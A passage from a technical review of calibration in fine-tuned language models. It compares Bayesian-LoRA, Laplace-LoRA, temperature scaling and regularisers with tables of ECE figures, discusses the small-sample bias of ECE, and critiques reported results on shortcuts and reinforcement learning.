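*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also learns the spread of the weights during training. It generates each LoRA matrix from a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, and learns the distribution of that matrix. The loss combines the average cross-entropy over sampled weights with a penalty for moving the distribution away from its prior, so here the prior does act as a regulariser during fine-tuning.

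The paper's headline result is a reduction in ECE of up to 84%. That figure comes from the smaller WinoGrande set, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. These are the averages over the same six tasks on Llama 2:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Test loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature scaling | 75.7 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1 | 4.8 | 0.57 |
| BLoB | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0 | 5.0 | 0.56 |

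Bayesian-LoRA's clearest advantage is accuracy. On the smaller WinoGrande set, its test loss is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each option a probability of one half. Despite the low ECE, it must therefore still assign very high confidence to some wrong answers.

The comparison is also uneven. The ECE figures for plain LoRA, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported, while Lin and colleagues trained Bayesian-LoRA with label smoothing of 0.1 and a learning rate ten times as high. Those settings could explain part of the gain, but one experiment suggests otherwise. On OpenBookQA, Bayesian-LoRA with almost no randomness had an ECE of 9.8%, matching plain LoRA, while the full method reached 5.7%.

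The gain over temperature scaling was larger on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the models write out their reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 12.2% to 10.7%, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 7.1% and Bayesian-LoRA to 5.8%.

On other tasks, newer models have less calibration error to correct. Plain LoRA on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an ECE of 4.3% on the hard ARC set, and Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 3.3%. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for these methods on models that process both images and text, plain LoRA had an ECE of 2.7% on a circuit-logic task, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.8%. When the same model was tested on a different logic task, the ECE was 11.9% with plain LoRA and 10.0% with temperature scaling, so temperature scaling did little to reduce the error on unfamiliar data.

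Other recent work varies the rank of the adapter. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of LoRA's ranks during training, then averages predictions made with different ranks switched off. It reports excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy. *BaRA* (2026), which adapts the rank to the task, uses the same six commonsense tasks as Laplace-LoRA. Its plain baseline has an ECE of 20.1% on the smaller WinoGrande set but 3.8% on BoolQ, the task with the most training data.

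### The cost of averaging

Most of these methods add little to training but make every prediction slower. Lin and colleagues measured the cost on the larger WinoGrande set, relative to plain LoRA:

| Method | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of three LoRA models | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB, four samples | 1.11 | 6.3 |
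| Bayesian-LoRA, two samples | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.23 | 2.8 |

The Llama 2 results for Bayesian-LoRA use four samples, which makes prediction take almost three times as long. The results for BLoB and Training-free Bayesianization use ten. Training-free Bayesianization also searches for the noise level, which took between 0.2 and 3.6 times as long as the original fine-tuning, depending mainly on training set size.

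Temperature scaling adds only a division to each prediction. It calibrates RoBERTa about as well as Laplace-LoRA on the GLUE tasks, so Laplace-LoRA's slower predictions are hard to justify there if held-out labels are available. Bayesian-LoRA can run as fast as plain LoRA if its average weights are merged into the pretrained ones, but each prediction then uses a single set of weights.

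## What the experiments agree on and where they differ

The table below compares the main experiments. The last column gives the ECE in percent on test data from the same source as the training data, first for plain fine-tuning and then for the method.

| Method | Model and tasks | What it discourages | Extra data | Extra cost | ECE, plain → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Label smoothing | BERT, QQP | Full confidence in any label | None | None | 2.7 → 6.3 |
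| Guided mixup | BERT, QQP | Full confidence on blended examples | None | Three inputs per example | 2.7 → 2.1 |
| PosCal | BERT, six binary tasks | Confidence that differs from training accuracy | None | Extra passes over the training set | 21.6 → 19.8 |
| Energy training | RoBERTa, six binary tasks | Mistaking artificial text for real text | Fillings from GPT-2 | Nine texts per labelled text | 12.0 → 7.7 |
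| Joint masked-word training | RoBERTa, QQP | Drift from the pretrained model's predictions | Wikipedia text | About twice the training time | 2.4 → 0.9 |
| JacHess | BERT, six binary tasks | Sharp changes in the features | 1,000 unlabelled texts | Second derivatives during training | 4.2 → 3.5 |
| JacHess | Llama 2, six binary tasks | Sharp changes in the features | 1,000 unlabelled texts | Second derivatives during training | 3.4 → 1.7 |
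| Laplace-LoRA | RoBERTa; RTE, MRPC and CoLA | Nothing (it averages over plausible weights) | None | Slower predictions | 11.6 → 5.6 |
| Temperature scaling | BERT, QQP | Nothing (it rescales the logits afterwards) | Held-out labels | Almost none | 2.7 → 1.0 |
| Temperature scaling | RoBERTa; RTE, MRPC and CoLA | Nothing (it rescales the logits afterwards) | Held-out labels | Almost none | 11.6 → 3.0 |

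Every method here except label smoothing improved on plain fine-tuning. The gains tend to be largest where the plain model was most overconfident, as with energy training on RTE. Properly fitted temperature scaling is hard to beat on text that resembles the training data.

Ranking the methods by the last column would be a mistake, though, because the rows start from such different baselines.

### Why the baselines disagree

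Averaged over the six binary tasks, plain fine-tuning has an ECE of 4.2% for BERT in the experiments of Jukić and Šnajder, 12.0% for RoBERTa in those of Tianxing He and colleagues, and 21.6% for BERT in those of Jung and colleagues. The 21.6% figure probably counts the errors of both classes, so half of it, 10.8%, is fairer to compare with the others. That is close to the 12.0% for RoBERTa, and 4.2% is well below both.

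The number of bins probably does not explain the average gap of seven points in ECE. The three studies used 8, 20 and 10 bins respectively, but if a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, however many bins there are. Fewer bins can hide errors that cancel out, and more bins add noise, but neither effect is likely to be that large.

The choice of model should have shifted the figures in the opposite direction, raising Jukić and Šnajder's ECE, since Xiao and colleagues found a lower in-domain ECE for RoBERTa than for BERT on all three of their tasks. Jukić and Šnajder's cap of 10,000 training examples should also have raised their ECE, because models trained on less data are usually more overconfident.

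That leaves the length and settings of training. Jukić and Šnajder do not report the number of passes over the data, but their average ECE shows that BERT cannot have been close to full confidence on the small tasks. BERT got 39% of the RTE answers wrong, so full confidence would have given it an ECE of 39% on that task. That alone would have added 6.5 points to the six-task average, which is only 4.2. Even if the other five tasks had no calibration error, the ECE on RTE could not have been above 25%, so BERT had probably not memorised RTE when training stopped. Capping QQP at 10,000 training pairs may also have kept calibration error low. For the same number of passes, training on the capped set takes about one thirty-sixth as many updates as training on all the pairs, so the logits have less time to grow.

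Other studies show how much the recipe matters. Four of them fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE without an added regulariser:

| Study | Training | ECE on RTE (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Tianxing He and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 27.9 |
| Tomihari and Sato | Full fine-tuning | 21.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | LoRA | 20.9 |
| Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal | Full fine-tuning | 5.5 |

Readers can safely compare a method only with the baseline from the same study, and even then the result may depend on how long the baseline was trained.

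Some published figures cannot be ordinary ECE. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5, on small training sets. They report an accuracy of 95.6% and an ECE of 0.941 on SST-2. A two-class classifier that accurate cannot have an ECE above 0.52, because its confidence in the class it predicts is never below 0.5.

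A closely related version of Flan-T5 has a reported ECE of 0.945 and a test loss of 0.271. A loss that low means the model gave the correct answer an average probability of at least 0.76, which rules out average confidence below 0.5, although a model that answers in words could in principle fall that low by spreading probability over its whole vocabulary. The reported ECEs are just below the accuracies on both SST-2 and RTE. This would happen if the code had compared accuracy with the probability of the answer the model rejected, but that explanation is only a guess.

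Li and colleagues also call a model well calibrated if its ECE is below 0.2. On average, the plain baselines of Jukić and Šnajder and of Tianxing He and colleagues would both meet that standard, leaving little for a regulariser to correct.

### How noisy the calibration error is

ECE is biased upwards on small test sets, however it is defined. Accuracy in a bin differs from confidence by chance, and taking the absolute value turns every such difference into a positive error.

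The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is right with probability $a$ and its $n$ predictions fall into $M$ equal groups. The accuracy of each group then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)M/n}$, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,a(1-a)\,M}{\pi n}}.$$

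Half of RTE's development set has about 138 examples. With five groups and an accuracy of 72%, the formula gives 0.07 for a model with no calibration error whatsoever. The table repeats the calculation for half of each development set, using the accuracies of Tianxing He and colleagues' plain RoBERTa:

| Task | Test examples | Accuracy | Expected ECE if calibrated, 5 groups | Expected ECE if calibrated, 10 groups | Reported ECE, plain |
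|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 138 | 0.724 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.279 |
| MRPC | 204 | 0.862 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.133 |
| SST-2 | 436 | 0.942 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| QNLI | 2,731 | 0.929 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| QQP | 20,215 | 0.904 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.034 |

These figures are rough, because real predictions do not divide into equal groups. They are enough to show that the plain model is overconfident on RTE, but a difference of two or three points between two well-calibrated models on the same examples could easily be due to chance.

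Calibrated models get the full upward bias. When a model is badly overconfident in every bin, the chance differences mostly cancel as ECE adds up the gaps, so its ECE is noisy but hardly biased. A regulariser that completely corrected calibration on RTE would therefore seem to lower ECE from 0.28 to about 0.07, and one that left a true error of 0.03 might score just as well. Models that give nearly every answer the same confidence also have an advantage, because with all 138 answers in one bin the expected error from chance drops to 0.03.

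One way to correct the bias is to use squared gaps. In a bin of $n_m$ predictions with true accuracy $a$, the measured squared gap exceeds the true one by $a(1-a)/n_m$ on average, so subtracting an estimate of this excess removes the bias. If a bin of 28 RTE answers has a measured accuracy of 0.72 and a gap of 0.10, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is about 0.0075. This leaves 0.0025, which corresponds to a gap of 0.05. The corrected value can be negative in a single small bin, so the correction is useful only after averaging over bins.

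Another common change is to put the same number of answers in each bin. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* does this, following a 2019 proposal by Nixon and colleagues. This prevents bins from containing only one answer, but chance differences between confidence and accuracy still count as calibration error.

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, prefer to judge models by cross-entropy on test data. Cross-entropy needs no bins and, unlike ECE, rewards a model for separating safe answers from risky ones. They divide it by the cross-entropy of a system that ignores the text and always predicts the class frequencies, so a score of 1 means that the model's probabilities are no better than those frequencies. They cite a 2023 study of trivia questions in which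 the original probabilities had the best Brier score and the recalibrated ones had the best ECE. They would choose the model with the better Brier score, because recalibration had made confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

There is good reason to use cross-entropy to choose between models. It is less useful for testing whether a regulariser improves calibration because, like the Brier score, it also rewards accuracy. To test that, a study also needs the expected calibration error (ECE) and the ECE that a calibrated model would get on the same test set.

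### Whether regularisers beat rescaling

*Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) compared plain and regularised models after fitting a temperature to each. The regularisers were label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty on the logits. The models were small networks trained from scratch on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts to be sorted into 20 topics. These are the results on the newsgroup posts. The last column is for histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out examples in the same bin.

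| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) | ECE after histogram binning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 72.9 | 20.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Label smoothing | 72.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Penalty on the logits | 73.6 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Focal loss | 59.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Every regulariser beat plain training by a wide margin before temperature scaling, but only the penalty on the logits beat it afterwards. On all three image datasets, plain training had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling, although label smoothing was only 0.02 points behind on one of them.

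Wang and colleagues think that the regularisers discard information about which examples are hard. Suppose a plain classifier gives the easy half of its answers a logit gap of 8.8 and gets 95% of them right, and gives the hard half a gap of 2.5 and gets 70% right. Its ECE is about 0.14, but a temperature of 3 makes confidence match accuracy almost exactly in both halves. Now suppose a regulariser shrinks the gaps to 1.9 and 1.3 without changing any answer. The ECE drops to 0.08, but temperature scaling cannot lower it further, because the easy half needs a lower temperature and the hard half a higher one.

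To test this explanation, they recorded when the network permanently learned each training image, and treated images learned late as hard. In plain networks the largest logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed that range until easy and hard images were difficult to tell apart. They also tried the reverse of focal loss, which pushes confident predictions further towards full confidence. It usually made calibration worse before temperature scaling, but on two of the image datasets it gave a lower ECE than plain training when both were temperature-scaled.

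This finding may not apply directly to GLUE. The networks had no pretraining, and Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser by its ECE before rescaling, though a weaker setting might have worked better afterwards. The last column of the table also suggests that much of the information survives, because histogram binning, which can correct easy and hard groups separately, brought label smoothing to within 0.2 points of plain training. The finding mostly concerns regularisers that lower confidence on all examples and are followed by rescaling with a single temperature.

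The evidence for pretrained models is mixed. After temperature scaling, Desai and Durrett's smoothed BERT did far worse than plain BERT on QQP, perhaps because the temperature was badly fitted. Guided mixup with label smoothing matched plain training on QQP and halved the error on tweets. The model may learn something about unfamiliar text from guided mixup that it can't get from rescaling.

Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pretrained models, testing five encoders in two sizes on sentiment, inference and sentence continuation. Of the four ways they tried to adjust a model's confidence, temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by averaging over dropout and then ensembles of five models. The fourth, a Bayesian version of the classification head, raised ECE. Xiao and colleagues suspect that ensembles did less well than in earlier work on ordinary networks because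 all the members start from the same pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned BERT with five different losses. Focal loss, label smoothing and a calibration penalty all gave better calibration than cross-entropy, and they recommend focal loss together with temperature scaling. But they compared the losses without temperature scaling, so they did not test the combination they recommend. That combination did worse than plain training with temperature scaling in all four of Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

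Estienne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for small datasets, though it is not conclusive. They used LoRA to fine-tune the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on five classification tasks, including SST-2 with 32 to 512 examples, and repeated the main experiments on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. LoRA alone gave the best decisions but overconfident probabilities. Label smoothing and early stopping improved the probabilities but often slightly reduced accuracy, and no single smoothing strength suited every task. An L2 penalty helped less reliably.

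They then added a temperature without permanently giving up any training data:

1. Fine-tune on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Fit the temperature on the other 30%, which this model has not seen.
3. Fine-tune a new model on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

The model fine-tuned without a regulariser, with a temperature fitted on held-out examples, matched or beat every regularised version on both cross-entropy and error rate. Adding a regulariser brought no further gain. Fitting the temperature on the fine-tuning examples had no effect, as expected.

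The method relies on the two models being about equally overconfident, which seems to hold well enough in practice. On RTE it would leave about 750 examples for fitting the temperature without using the development set, so the usual objection that small tasks have no labels to spare would not apply. It does require a second fine-tuning run, but most of the regularisers need more compute than that when the search for a good strength is included.

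Estienne and colleagues did not test energy training, JacHess or joint masked-word training, and all their test data came from the same source as the training data. A regulariser could still be useful if it improved accuracy, separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, or lowered confidence on unfamiliar text.

### Low calibration error and shortcuts

A classifier can have a low ECE and still rely on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five pretrained models on eight tasks and identified the words that most influenced each prediction. They count a prediction as a shortcut if those words are among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, between 92% and 97% of predictions were shortcuts, and every model had an ECE of 0.01.

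I don't think the data support their stronger claim that better-calibrated models rely on shortcuts more. The pattern comes mainly from the two-class tasks, where the ECE figures look wrong. On SST-2 they range from 0.44 to 0.47 for models with F1 scores of 90 to 95, but an overconfident model that accurate would have an ECE of about 0.10 at most.

A likely cause is that the code compared accuracy with the probability of the positive class instead of the predicted class. A good classifier would then be off by nearly 1 on every negative review and almost 0 on every positive one. About half of the reviews are negative, so the result would be close to 0.46. The tasks with more classes show no clear pattern. For classifying questions by type, BERT used shortcuts the most (97% of predictions) and had by far the worst calibration (an ECE of 0.39).

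The definition of a shortcut is also broad. It includes relying on the word "awesome" to recognise a positive review, as well as relying on an exclamation mark.

The weaker claim, that a model can rely on shortcuts and still be well calibrated, is surely right. If a shortcut gives the correct answer for 95% of the test texts, a confidence of 0.95 on those texts is justified. If the shortcut worked for only 70% of texts from another source and the confidence stayed at 0.95, the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.25, which could not have been predicted from the original test.

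### What carries over to later models

Experiments by Estienne and colleagues suggest that newer decoders become overconfident in much the same way as BERT when fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, and that the same correction, which takes little compute, works for them too. GLUE is a less useful test for newer models. Li and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 saw SST-2 and RTE during instruction tuning. It reached 94.7% on SST-2 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised that by only one percentage point.

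Many newer models also learn by reinforcement, and here plain fine-tuning looks like the well-calibrated option. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. One version learned the right answers to 500 examples with cross-entropy. Another wrote out its reasoning before each answer and received a reward if the answer was right. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter model:

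| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commonsense questions | Original | 80.5 | 16.8 | 0.86 |
| Commonsense questions | Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Commonsense questions | Reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 14.8 | 0.91 |
| Content moderation | Original | 81.8 | 17.3 | 0.95 |
| Content moderation | Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1 | 3.9 | 0.33 |
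| Content moderation | Reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 10.7 | 0.95 |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE only by making the model more accurate, and the model remained as overconfident relative to its error rate as before. Supervised fine-tuning cut the ratio of ECE to error rate to about a third, close to plain RoBERTa's 0.35 on QQP. Five passes over only 500 examples come to fewer than 80 updates, which may explain why the ratio was not closer to RoBERTa's on RTE, another small dataset.

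The comparison is not quite fair to reinforcement learning, because some of the difference in calibration probably comes from that version reasoning before it answers, rather than from the training method. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats the conclusion. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, still with near-total confidence. The probability of the last token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right.

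The advantage of supervised fine-tuning also depends on the measure. The smallest model had an ECE of 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% after reinforcement learning, on science questions that neither version was trained on. A related measure that averages over all the answer options, not just the chosen one, gave 4.7% and 5.2%.

The same researchers added a cross-entropy term to reinforcement learning as a regulariser. It pulls the probabilities towards an even split between the options when the answer is wrong, and rewards full confidence as usual when it is right. They also tried isotonic regression, a flexible form of rescaling that preserves the order of the predictions, on models trained with and without the term. The rescaling used labelled moderation examples. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over the three model sizes. XSTest is a separate set of safe and unsafe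 prompts.

| Reinforcement learning | Content moderation | XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| With the regulariser | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Plain, then rescaled | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| With the regulariser, then rescaled | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Rescaling alone beat the regulariser alone, as it often has with smaller models. But unlike in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the regularised models were still ahead on average after rescaling, and their lead was larger on the unfamiliar prompts. The results varied considerably between model sizes, and on XSTest the largest model did better without the regulariser. The researchers also picked their checkpoints by performance on the test set, so all of these results may be somewhat too favourable.
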